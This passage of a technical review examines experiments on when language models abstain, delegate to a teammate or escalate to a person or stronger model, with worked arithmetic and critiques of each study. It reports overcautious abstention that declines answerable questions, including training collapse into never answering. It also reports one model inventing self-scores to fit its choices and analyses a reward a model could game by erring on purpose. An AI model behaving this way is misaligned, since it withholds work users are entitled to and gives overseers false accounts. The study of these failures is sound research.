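None of these experiments gave one model the same questions under three prompts: the payoffs alone, the payoffs with the threshold they imply, and the threshold as an instruction. Separating the effect of the arithmetic from the effect of the wording would require that comparison. The experiments also used mostly small or older models, and none included a flagship model released in 2026, so the flat response to penalties may not hold for the strongest current systems.

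## Offering another answerer in place of silence

The prompts in the payoff experiments usually stated what abstaining was worth. When the model can instead defer to a teammate, a stronger model or a person, the prompt often leaves it to estimate the value of deferring. The choice also depends on the model's general tendency to defer, so a deferral may reflect low confidence in its own answer, a high estimate of the teammate's ability, or just that tendency.

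### What another answerer is worth

A model should answer by itself unless the other answerer is more likely to be right by a wide enough margin to justify the cost of asking. Both the other answerer's accuracy and the cost can be hard to estimate. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on content moderation, calculates the cost of human review as review time multiplied by the reviewer's hourly rate. Suppose a two-minute review at $30 an hour costs $1, and an uncaught error costs $4. If the reviewer is always right, the model should decide alone whenever it is at least 75% likely to be right. If the reviewer is right 90% of the time, the threshold falls to 65%, so a model that assumes a perfect reviewer will escalate too many cases.

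In the moderation system, a separate predictor decides when the model should defer. It estimates the model's chance of being right and sends the doubtful cases to another answerer. To test whether a model can judge for itself when to defer, an experimenter has to give it evidence about the other answerer and let it choose.

### The Delegate Game

In the Delegate Game, Ackerman gave the model a simulated teammate whose accuracy he could set. The prompt opens with a constructed record of 50 earlier questions. For each one, the record gives the model's own answer from a baseline test and whether the teammate was right. It leaves out whether the model was right and what the teammate answered. The model then either answers each new question or leaves it to the teammate, with the goal of maximising the number the team gets right.

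If the teammate got 20 of the 50 questions right, the model should answer whenever it is at least 40% likely to be right. Even a model that used the record perfectly could not determine that threshold exactly, because the teammate's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 54%.

Ackerman also hoped the teammate's record would discourage the model from imitating human writing about which questions are hard, because the teammate's results show a different pattern of difficulty.

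The questions tested scientific reasoning (GPQA) and factual knowledge (SimpleQA). In an earlier round, described in Ackerman's interim report *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, eight of 11 models were more accurate on the GPQA questions they kept than on the whole set, but the same was true of only two models on SimpleQA. The GPQA questions were multiple-choice and the SimpleQA questions were open-ended, so either the subject or the format could have caused the difference. Ackerman therefore made an open-ended version of GPQA and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA. In the final experiment, with 17 models, neither subject nor format significantly affected how well the models' choices tracked their knowledge.

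The early contrast arose partly because a gain in accuracy depends on several things. Some models delegated so much or so little that their accuracy barely changed, and others gave worse answers in the game than in the baseline test. The interim report therefore also correlated the choice to answer with correctness in the baseline test. By this measure, most models showed some ability on all four question sets, and the highest correlation was 0.32. The table of outcomes estimated earlier for GPT-4o, from the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, gives a correlation of 0.10.

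### Correctness and entropy as predictors

Ackerman used two measures from the baseline test to predict which questions a model would keep. One was whether its baseline answer was right. The other, available only for multiple-choice questions and models that reveal their token probabilities, was the entropy of those probabilities:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of option *i*. Entropy is 2 when a model puts 25% on each of four options and about 0.24 when it puts 97% on one and 1% on each of the others. High entropy therefore means the model was unsure.

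To control for surface cues, Ackerman used subject area and human-rated difficulty for GPQA questions, and topic and answer type for SimpleQA questions. He also used each question's length and share of non-letter characters. For models with token probabilities, he added the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. A partial correlation removes what these cues predict from both the confidence measure and the decision, then correlates what remains.

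The strongest partial correlation with correctness was 0.3, while the strongest with entropy was nearly 0.5. Squaring these figures shows that correctness accounts for about 9% of the remaining variation in decisions and entropy for just under 25%.

Correctness is a demanding measure because an unsure model is sometimes right by luck. In the baseline test, the probability a model put on its chosen option separated right answers from wrong ones with a score between 0.5 and 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. A model that followed this confidence perfectly would still have kept many questions it got wrong. Entropy avoids that problem, but it shows only whether the model's decisions to defer follow its uncertainty, which may be a poor predictor of its errors.

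Newer models generally did better. The trend in correctness was significant on three of the four question sets. The newest models tested date from August 2025, so another test is needed to know whether the trend holds for current frontier models.

### Willingness to hand over a question

Nearly all the models delegated more when the teammate's record was better, so they used the evidence about its ability. But some rarely delegated even to a teammate that had answered all 50 questions correctly. Rarely delegating hides any ability these models have to estimate their own accuracy, because they answer questions whether their confidence is high or low.

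OpenAI's models stood out for their bias towards answering. Ackerman tested four of them on four question sets and found a significant bias in 15 of the 16 combinations. The non-reasoning version of GPT-5 had the strongest bias. Ackerman suggests that the bias comes from training on human feedback.

His measure of this bias, for a teammate with accuracy *q*, was

bias = FPR · q − FNR · (1 − q)

FPR is the share of questions the model answered despite getting them wrong in the baseline test, and FNR is the share it delegated despite getting them right. A positive result is meant to indicate overconfidence, but the result can also be positive when a model chooses correctly, if it is better than its teammate. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right on every question and its teammate is right 60% of the time. The model should answer everything, yet its bias would be 0.3 × 0.6 = +0.18.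 Ackerman acknowledges that the score also depends on calibration and adds a version based on token probabilities, but these aren't available for GPT-5, so the count of 15 can't come from that version. The finding is good evidence that providers differ, but weaker evidence of how large the bias is.

Other models leaned the opposite way. Grok 3 delegated an obscure question to a teammate that had got only 5 of 50 right, "as a test to see if they might have specific knowledge". Its reply also included the answer it would otherwise have given, which matched its baseline answer. The prompt never gave Claude Opus 4.1 its own score, but its replies included invented scores that fit its decisions. It delegated in a reply that put its score at 11 out of 50 and answered in another that put it at 32.

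According to the interim report, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated to a teammate too much, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash too little. The same general pattern appeared when there was no teammate and a model could pass instead. These tendencies therefore don't seem specific to teammates, and misjudging the teammate can't be their main cause.

### When delegation helps the team

Good delegation should make the team more accurate than either member alone. If the teammate is right with probability *q* on every question,

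team accuracy = coverage × selective accuracy + (1 − coverage) × q

As with the fixed policies for abstaining, the team is more accurate than either member alone only when *q* is higher than the model's accuracy on the questions it hands over and lower than its accuracy on the questions it keeps.

In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, passing the questions GPT-4o skipped to a teammate would have beaten both GPT-4o alone and the teammate alone only if the teammate's accuracy was between about 59.5% and 69.1%. With a 65% accurate teammate, the team would have got 66.8% right, 1.8 points better than the teammate alone. If GPT-4o had handed the same teammate exactly the questions it would get wrong, the team would have reached 87.3%. With a 40% accurate teammate and the questions GPT-4o actually skipped, the team would have got 52.6% right, compared with 63.7% for GPT-4o alone.

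Of the 17 models in the Delegate Game, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet was part of a team that outscored both of its members working alone on any question set. Its team gained 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA, though some luck may have contributed, given how many combinations of model and question set there were. In the large majority of cases, the team did substantially worse than its better member would have done alone.

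Changed answers partly explain this. On questions the models kept, their answers differed from those in the baseline test nearly 30% of the time, so a model could be right to keep a question and still lose the point by changing its answer. Excluding the changed answers reduced the advantage of newer models but did not remove it.

### Cues that point the wrong way

A model that relies on a question's surface features to decide when to delegate will sometimes delegate questions it could answer correctly. Ackerman found that, for nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation, models delegated more on questions they tended to get right. Several models delegated factual questions with numerical answers, although they had done better than average on those questions when answering alone.

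These errors are more consistent with the models imitating people than with their having learned which kinds of question they are good at. A person might well hesitate over an exact figure, but a model that had learned its strengths would have kept the numerical questions. The visible features and the models' estimates of what other people would know also often predicted delegation at least as well as entropy did.

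He then tested whether the teammate made any difference, using a version in which a model could either pass or gain or lose a point by answering. The results were broadly similar, but the estimate of how many people would know the answer predicted passing better than it predicted delegation, by 0.07 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Entropy predicted delegation better than passing by 0.036, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

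Having a teammate may therefore reduce imitation a little, though the two games also had different thresholds. If passing earned 0 points, a model should have answered when it was at least 50% confident, whereas the threshold for delegating depended on the teammate. More of the easy-looking questions may have fallen near the threshold in one game than in the other.

Confidence ratings did worse than the Delegate Game. Across most models and question sets, ratings followed the surface cues more closely than delegation did and followed entropy less closely. This supports Ackerman's reason for using a choice.

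### What the controls cannot exclude

In the main game, the model chooses between the answer letters and a letter for delegating, so it could delegate just because no answer letter has a high enough probability, without judging its confidence. Ackerman therefore removed this direct competition in a second version, where the model first gives only its decision and sees the question again if it chooses to answer. Delegation still generally followed entropy, though less closely. However, he ran this version only on selected models that had already succeeded in the main game, and a model may start working out an answer before it gives its decision.

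The controls for surface cues leave larger gaps, because a few labels, the question's length and an estimate of public knowledge can't capture every cue to a question's difficulty, such as an obscure name. Ackerman also lacked the estimate of public knowledge for models without token probabilities, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

Singh and colleagues examined a different kind of experiment, in which models learned from examples to predict labels derived from their own internal states. They found that classifiers given only the input text did equally well. The equivalent check for the Delegate Game would be to train a classifier to predict from the text of the questions which ones a model gets right, then add its predictions to the controls.

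Training may also have taught a model which kinds of question it handles badly. Ackerman doubts this is the whole explanation, because models from several companies succeeded, and they did as well on obscure facts that their developers were unlikely to have prepared them for. But a model could learn that obscure facts are generally hard for language models, which would help it on those questions without any knowledge of its own state.

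A stricter test would check whether a model's decisions to delegate match its own baseline results more closely than they match the results of another model with similar accuracy. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) made a related comparison for models that interpret images. The probability a model assigned to its answers carried some information specific to that model, but using it did not lead to better decisions than using other models' results.

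*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) found no significant model-specific self-knowledge in models' stated confidence. Mathematics looked like an exception until Moran and Whiting noticed that reasoning models were trying to solve the problems before rating themselves. Because they tested stated confidence, their result does not contradict the link between delegation and entropy, but it makes it more plausible that much of what looks like self-knowledge is a sense of which questions are hard for any model.

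### Escalating to a person

The Delegate Game leaves out the cost of a reviewer's time. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested eight models on decisions with recorded outcomes. The models predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender had approved a loan application, whether people had labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user had rated higher.

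In each trial, the language model first made a prediction, usually with a hint from a simple statistical model. A hint might be that lenders had approved 91% of applications from people with a credit score above 700. The language model then saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person. In some conditions, the prompt also described acting on a wrong answer as four times as bad as passing the case on.

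With a cost ratio of *R*, the best threshold is 1 − 1/*R*, so a ratio of 4 gives 75%. This assumes the person is always right. That is reasonable for a user's taste in films, but a person reviewing a hotel booking doesn't know whether the guest will cancel, so the realistic threshold there would be lower.

The hint supplies an accuracy estimate, much as Moon told models how likely their answers were to be correct, so the experiment mainly tests how a model acts on that estimate. All eight models escalated less as the accuracy rose, but their thresholds differed widely. For prompts that mentioned no costs, the table shows the accuracy at which a straight line fitted to each model's choices reaches an escalation rate of 50%.

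| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5 nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% |

A value above 100% means that the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if it were always right. None of these thresholds is a mistake, since the prompt didn't say how to weigh errors against escalations. But a company that replaced GPT-5 nano with GPT-5 mini could see far fewer cases reach its staff without changing its instructions. Neither size nor design predicted the threshold. The larger model was more cautious in the Qwen family, while the smaller model was more cautious in the GPT-5 family.

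DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also removed the hint and recorded how often each model escalated. They took the stated accuracy that had produced the same escalation rate as the model's estimate of its own accuracy. By this measure, models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5 mini's average estimate of 80% nearly matched its actual accuracy of 78%, but only because large errors cancelled out. Its estimates were up to 38 points too low on some loan applications and up to 27 points too high on some comments. This method is valid only if removing the hint changes nothing except the model's confidence. A model might also hesitate to act because it has been given no supporting evidence.

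When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju instead gave six of the models moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save, the models escalated between 68% and 100% of the cases, and the hint made little difference to how often they did so. Models can therefore escalate because of the kind of decision involved, just as they can refuse a harmful request whose answer they know.

### Reasoning and training

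Stating the cost helped most when the model could also reason at length. The table shows how often two models made the right choice at a cost ratio of 4, where the right choice was to escalate if accuracy for that type of case was below 75%.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and cost | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and extended reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
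| Hint, cost and extended reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen3.5-9B, neither change did much by itself, but together they raised the score by almost 17 points. GPT-5 mini improved by 11 points from stating the cost in the prompt alone, perhaps because even its lowest setting allows some reasoning. The runs with extended reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, against 250 for the others, so their results are less precise.

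In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, reasoning did not make DeepSeek-V3.2's choices match its stated confidence more closely. But DeepSeek-V3.2 had to estimate its own chance of being right, while these models could read an estimate in the prompt. Reasoning may therefore help mainly with the arithmetic, once a usable estimate is available.

Fine-tuning results support this reading. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of taking the accuracy from the hint, calculating the expected cost of acting and comparing it with the cost of escalating. The trained model chose correctly in 98.3% to 100% of cases across cost ratios from 2 to 50 and three ways of stating the cost. It scored 100% on the film task, which was not in its training data.

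Without the hint, the share of cases in which the model chose correctly fell to about 84% on the two tasks checked. Training had taught the model to compare an accuracy estimate with a threshold but not to produce the estimate, so it followed the same steps with a made-up figure, usually between 75% and 85%. A rough figure is good enough at very high or low cost ratios, which kept the average up. At a ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75%, the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

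### Escalating to a stronger model partway through

A small model can also hand over a problem while it is still working on it. Davidov and colleagues studied stopping during reasoning when the alternative was a fixed reward. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, replaced that reward with a stronger model. In his notation, a wrong answer costs *L*, calling the stronger model costs γ, each further step costs κ, and the stronger model is right with probability *q*. If the only other choice is to finish the answer, the small model should escalate at step *t* of *T* when its chance of success is below

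q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

The last term is the cost of the remaining steps, so the threshold is highest at the start. With the values in Shaikh's simulation, it falls from about 83% to 75%. Applied literally, this rule escalated too many problems early, because a few more steps often show whether an answer is going well. In the simulation, it escalated 68% of problems and got 93.4% right, while a rule that accounted for the value of waiting escalated 40% and got 96.0% right.

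In August 2026, Shaikh added a first small test on real models, with 257 short programming tasks. The small model was a Qwen coding model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the larger one had 7 billion. A rule outside the small model tracked its token probabilities and called the larger model when the estimated chance of success fell below a fixed threshold. As with the probes that Davidov and colleagues used, the test shows that the model's output contains useful warning signs, but not that the model chooses to defer.

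| Policy | Tasks solved | Tokens, relative to the small model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 62.3% | 1.00 |
| Escalate after a finished answer | 75.0% | 1.41 |
| Escalate while answering | 74.7% | 0.98 |
| Larger model alone | 80.9% | Not given |

Escalating while answering handed off 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through. Handing off a random 37% of the tasks would have solved about 69% of them overall, so choosing which tasks to hand off gained between 5 and 6 points.

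Early escalation saves proportionally less in cost than in tokens, because the comparison counts tokens from the larger and smaller models equally. If cost per token grows in proportion to model size and the escalated tasks are of average length, escalating partway through an answer costs nearly twice as much as using the small model alone, while waiting for a finished answer costs almost three times as much. Early escalation is therefore still cheaper than waiting. Shaikh tested one pair of models on one set of tasks in a single run.

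The test also shows why a second model's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to how much it helps. The larger model solved 96% of the tasks that the small model solved, but only 56% of those the small model failed. Even if the rule had escalated only the small model's 97 failures, the pair would have solved 83.3% of the tasks, barely more than the larger model alone.

Language models often make the same errors as each other. In a test based on the card game Hanabi, *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found that three copies of Claude Opus 5.5 were equivalent to only about 1.1 independent observers on one kind of judgment. The teammate's record in the Delegate Game gives a model some idea of the teammate's overall accuracy. To decide well when to delegate to a real teammate, the model would need to know the teammate's accuracy on the questions the model itself finds hard.

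## How abstention becomes indiscriminate

Abstention is indiscriminate when a model declines questions it would get right about as often as those it would get wrong. A prompt can make abstention less selective by suggesting that "Unknown" is a likely answer. Training can have the same effect if it penalizes errors so heavily that the model stops answering.

### Adding "Unknown" to a true-or-false question

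*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three lightweight commercial models on 1,000 logic problems. Half came from FLD, a synthetic set whose proofs take 1 to 20 steps, and half from FOLIO, which people wrote in ordinary language. Each problem gave some premises and a hypothesis that was either true or false. The models judged every problem twice, once with only "True" and "False" as options and once with "Unknown" added.

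Adding the option cut average accuracy from 79.4% to 59.5%, and the models chose it on 34.5% of the problems. The table's last two columns are calculated from the published shares, the last one on the assumption that a model's answers did not change between the two runs.

| Problems and model | Correct, two options | Correct, with "Unknown" | Chose "Unknown" | Correct among answered | Would be correct among skipped |
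|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLD, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 92% | 60% |
| FLD, GPT-5.4-nano | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% | 76% | 56% |
| FLD, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% | 88% | 58% |
| FOLIO, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% | 94% | 60% |
| FOLIO, GPT-5.4-nano | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% | 93% | 55% |
| FOLIO, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% | 94% | 57% |

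On four-choice questions about science, medicine and other subjects, adding "Unknown" as a fifth option lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

Controls ruled out simple explanations. Replacing the words with letters changed the abstention rate by at most 6.3 points, and moving "Unknown" to a different position changed it by at most 4.1. When Ling and colleagues repeated the problems a model had skipped, it chose "Unknown" all three times on 66% of them, so the choices were not random.

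One control replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean". The models chose these words almost as often, and one described "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty" in its reply. Ling and colleagues conclude that adding an option triggers abstention, whatever the option is called. But their FLD prompts also changed the question. With two options, the question was whether the hypothesis was true or false. With three, it was whether the hypothesis was "true, false, or undetermined", even when the third label was "Triangular". A model could reasonably have treated "Triangular" as meaning "undetermined". The four-choice prompts never mentioned an undetermined answer, which may be one reason "Unknown" had so little effect there. A cleaner test would add the random word without changing the original question.

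### Could the models have answered?

Ling and colleagues then took the problems on which a model had chosen "Unknown" and asked them again without that option. The models got 66.1% right on average, and Ling and colleagues infer that the models could have answered but abstained anyway.

A guess between two options is right half the time, so much of that 66% could be luck. If a model can solve a share α of these problems and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is α + (1 − α)/2. Setting this to 66.1% gives an α of 32%, a figure Ling and colleagues also report. By this estimate, the models could solve about a third of the problems they skipped.

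Even a third may be too high, because the model got a second attempt in the same conversation, after being urged to pay more attention and told that the problem could be reasoned out. The first run, with two options and no such encouragement, is a better forced trial. By the estimates in the table, the models would have got about 58% of the skipped problems right in that run, which implies that they knew only about 15% of them.

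The calculation also assumes that guessing is right half the time, which holds only if the skipped problems are evenly split between true and false. In one FOLIO example, the hypothesis is that Jack is a thing and an iPhone. The premises imply that Jack is human and state that he is either a human or a phone, so the hypothesis is false. GPT-5.4-nano's reasoning established only that the premises don't require Jack to be an iPhone, and it output "Uncertain", FOLIO's label for "Unknown". With only two options, a model that treats "not proven" as "false" would answer correctly without finding the contradiction. If two thirds of the skipped problems were false, answering "false" every time would score about 66%.

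The problems the models skipped were also much harder for them than the ones they answered, 91% of which they got right. Assuming their answers would have stayed the same, they skipped about 25% of the problems they would have got right and 71% of those they would have got wrong. This 46-point gap is far wider than the 10-point gap for GPT-4o in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues. If abstaining scores zero and an error loses between about 1.4 and 10 points, these choices would have scored higher than either always answering or never answering. The prompt therefore greatly increased abstention but did not make it indiscriminate.

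Some answers were still lost unnecessarily. On one FLD problem, GPT-5.4-nano worked through a chain of five facts to the right answer when it had only two options. With "Unknown" as a third option, it looked for one of the intermediate facts, didn't find it stated directly and stopped. This supports withholding "Unknown" until a model has finished reasoning.

When asked why they had chosen "Unknown", the models attributed the choice to the problem rather than to their own ability in 94.6% to 100% of cases. Ling and colleagues interpret this as a failure of self-knowledge. In these logic sets, however, "Unknown" means that the premises don't settle the question, so attributing the choice to the problem only restates the answer. That answer is wrong, but it isn't an admission of ignorance. On 600 other problems whose premises really didn't settle the question, the models chose "Unknown" 85%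 of the time. Offering "undetermined" and "I don't know" as separate options would distinguish judgments about the problem from admissions of ignorance.

Ling and colleagues also looked for the right answer in the models' written reasoning. In cases where a model had abstained, a separate classifier found the right answer 40.6% of the time and the opposite answer 37.4% of the time, which the researchers acknowledge is no better than an even split. A partner company supplied the models from its own servers, and the researchers say these versions perform very differently from the public ones, so the exact rates may not apply to the models most people use.

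Training also contributes to the effect. Ling and colleagues compared Google's open Gemma 4 models before and after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. The tuned models abstained much more than the untuned ones in the two smaller sizes, but the difference largely disappeared in the two larger ones. Ling and colleagues suggest that the training examples reward "this can't be determined" in the same way whether a problem is unanswerable or merely hard.

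### How a penalty can silence a model

Reinforcement learning can increase abstention much further. It makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of replies that earned higher rewards during training. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses λ points and abstaining earns 0. The model should then answer when its probability of being correct exceeds the usual threshold of λ/(1 + λ). Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, show how training on this reward can instead produce a model that never answers.

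Suppose λ is 4, so the threshold is 80%. Half of the training questions are easy, and the model has a 90% chance of getting each one right. The other half are hard, and its chance on each is 20%. Answering an easy question earns 0.5 points on average, while answering a hard one loses 3. At first the model answers everything and averages −1.25 points per question.

The losses on the hard questions train the model to answer less. It would keep answering the easy ones if it could adjust its behaviour on each question separately, but the same parameters affect both kinds, and a loss of 3 has a stronger effect than a gain of 0.5. The model therefore becomes less likely to answer in general, including on easy questions, where answering yields a gain.

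Once the model rarely answers, it rarely finds out that answering an easy question pays. Let *P* be its probability of answering and *v* the internal score that determines *P*. Training changes *v* in proportion to

P(1 − P) · [m − β(v − v₀)]

where *m* is the average reward for answering, *v*₀ is the score before training and β is the strength of the anchor, a penalty developers usually add to keep a model close to its original behaviour. The factor *P*(1 − *P*) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand. It multiplies both forces that could bring the answers back, the reward for answering well and the pull of the anchor, so recovery stalls.

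The anchor also imposes only a small penalty for never answering. If the model originally answered 88% of the time, that penalty is β · ln(1/0.12), or about 0.02 points per question at a β of 0.01. As the model stops answering, the average reward rises from −1.25 towards 0, so someone watching only the reward would think that training was going well.

GRPO, a common training method, can add a further distortion. It samples a group of replies to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and, in its standard form, divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight replies abstain and one answers. After the division, the answer gets a training signal of +√7 if it is right and −√7 if it is wrong, whatever λ is. A penalty of 9 then has the same effect as a penalty of 1, so the threshold falls from 90% to 50%. If all eight replies abstain, the group provides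 no reward signal.

### The collapse in practice

Che and colleagues prove that collapse in their model requires three conditions. Answering everything must lose points on average, the questions must share a bounded internal signal that controls the decision, and abstaining must be an action the model can take during training. Their theorems don't cover an ordinary language model, which uses the same parameters both to decide whether to answer and to write the answer, so they tested that case experimentally.

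In one experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, was trained on a mixture of factual questions it usually got right and ones it usually got wrong. It began each reply with a token that meant either answering or declining. On 500 other questions of the kind it usually got right, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, in all three runs. When forced to answer, it still got 94% to 97% right, so it still had the knowledge to answer them.

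In a control, Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, and the model kept answering. The losses on hard questions had therefore made it stop answering the easy ones. These runs did not divide by the standard deviation, so the distortion from that division cannot explain the collapse.

A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. It answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps, then began answering again and ended with an average probability of 65%. Recovery is therefore possible, but few developers would keep training for thousands of steps to reach it.

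Che and colleagues propose removing the option to abstain during training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence *c* between 0 and 1, and the developer applies a threshold only when the model is in use. The reward is

α · Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where *Y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term rewards accurate confidence, and α is the reward for being right. Without α, a model with a 30% chance of being right could earn 0.79 points on average by reporting 30%, but 1 point by answering wrongly on purpose and reporting 0%. With α at 2, the honest attempt earns 1.39 points and the deliberate error still earns 1. Any α above 1 makes improving the answers worthwhile.

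In three runs with the small model, coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The single run with the larger model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. The confidence came from a simple readout of the model's internal state, so these results don't show that a model could learn to state its confidence in words. All the runs used short factual questions and models from one family. Che and colleagues chose the training mixture so that answering everything would lose points.

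### How high the penalty can go

Collapse can also occur on an ordinary set of questions. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 100 steps on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. Before training, 70.1% of its answers were right. A model with accuracy *p* breaks even by answering everything when the penalty is *p*/(1 − *p*), which here is 2.34. They trained models at penalties above and below this value and tested them on 500 new problems.

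| Penalty | Threshold | Runs | Abstained after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.88 | 65% | 1 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 1 | 6% |
| 9.38 | 90% | 2 | at least 99% |

The original model had abstained on 2% of problems. At the highest penalty, the trained models declined even the problems that the original model had solved in all eight attempts. Answering those would probably have earned points, so declining them was not a sensible response to the penalty.

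The model in the run at 2.93 kept answering, although its accuracy began below the 75% needed to break even. Bottman and Oblomkov describe a race between answers becoming rarer and answers becoming more accurate. In this run, accuracy passed 75% within 40 steps, while the model was still answering. At 9.38, the models needed 90% accuracy but reached only 77% and 80% before they stopped answering. Accuracy also rose in the runs at 0.59, where the model hardly ever abstained, so most of the improvement was not due to skipping hard problems.

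In these runs, the models learned little about which individual problems to skip. At the two lower penalties, they still answered most problems on which their earlier success rate was below the threshold. At a penalty of 2.93, the model was somewhat selective, skipping 11% of the problems it had originally solved at most five times out of eight and 1% of the others. This fits the account by Che and colleagues, in which training mostly changes a model's general willingness to answer. The six runs locate the limit only roughly, and only for one small model.

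### When training with penalties works

Other experiments have used the same kind of reward to train models to abstain selectively. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, call their version Reinforced Hesitation and train a separate model for each penalty. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-4B on the harder levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. Some figures are calculated from the others, and the 6% may include unreadable replies.

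| Training penalty | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% | 93.3% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors and removed one correct answer per 100 problems. A penalty of 10 removed most of the remaining errors but also about 25 more correct answers, which is worthwhile only if errors are very harmful. If each error loses 10 points, the third model scores about 35 points per 100 problems, the second 25 and the first −25. If each error loses 1 point, the second model scores highest, with 81.

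These abstentions were far from indiscriminate. If all three models would give the same answers when forced to answer, the one trained at 10 skipped about 29% of the problems it would have got right and 76% of those it would have got wrong. This is only an estimate, because training can also change the answers, as it did in the TruthRL models that Zhang and colleagues analysed. Mohamadi and colleagues also used scores on held-out problems to choose which stage of each run to test, which would tend to exclude any stage where the model had stopped answering.

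Mohamadi and colleagues tracked abstention during training on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each inhabitant always lies or always tells the truth. With a penalty of 10, Qwen3-1.7B abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles at step 80 but on only 10% by step 300, while it kept abstaining on more than 95% of the hard ones. With a penalty of 20, it eventually abstained on everything. A surge in abstention can therefore be temporary or permanent, and a developer who stopped at step 80 could not have told which. Mohamadi and colleagues interpret the recovery as the model learning where to abstain, and the race that Bottman and Oblomkov describe is a possible mechanism.

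Even at a penalty of 1, some of the model's caution seems excessive. The model solved 77.5% of the puzzles and abstained on 19.5%. When Mohamadi and colleagues repeated each question until the model answered, up to 64 times, it solved 92.5% and abstained on 0.5%. So about four in five of the answers that replaced abstentions were correct, although the threshold for answering was only 50%. The model's chance of success may have been lower on its first attempt, since it answered only when a later line of reasoning gave it enough confidence.

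Training a separate model for each penalty is cumbersome, so Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model on MATH with varying penalties stated in the prompt. This model responded only weakly to the size of the penalty. Its abstention rate changed by 8 percentage points between penalties of 0 and 10, compared with 34 for the separate models.

### Rewarding abstention by difficulty

In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) adjust the training signal for abstaining to the difficulty of each question. They sample eight replies per question and calculate *p̂*, the share of attempted answers that are correct. The initial rewards are 1 for a correct answer, −1 for an error and 0 for abstaining. They then add 1 − 2*p̂* to the training signal for each abstention, which encourages abstaining when most attempts fail and discourages it when most succeed.

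Suppose one of the eight replies is correct, three are wrong and four abstain. Then *p̂* is 25%, and the signal for abstaining rises by 0.5, from about 0.38 to 0.88. Pan and colleagues add this 0.5 bonus after GRPO compares the rewards within the group. Adding it to the reward itself would raise the group's average and cut the signal for the one correct answer from 1.89 to 1.26. A version that did this improved abstention slightly but lowered accuracy by 0.76 points.

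The original reward already favours abstaining whenever the chance of being right is below 50%, although Pan and colleagues argue that it treats all questions as equally difficult. Their adjustment keeps the same threshold and favours abstaining more strongly below it. When all eight replies abstain, there are no attempts from which to calculate *p̂*, so the adjustment has no effect and could not correct a model that already abstains on everything.

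The reported gains are small. Pan and colleagues measure abstention by its F1 score, which combines the share of abstentions that were warranted with the share of unanswerable questions the model declined. TIAR had a higher F1 score than the original reward on 17 of 31 question sets, about what chance could produce. Its average F1 score was 71.9 out of 100, and its average accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 72.7% for the original reward. They don't report an error rate, so it is unclear how many false answers the method prevented. Each result also comes from a single training run. When they reduced the strength of the adjustment to 0.3, both accuracy and F1 collapsed. That is odd for a milder version of the same correction, and it suggests that the training may be unstable.

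### Too little abstention

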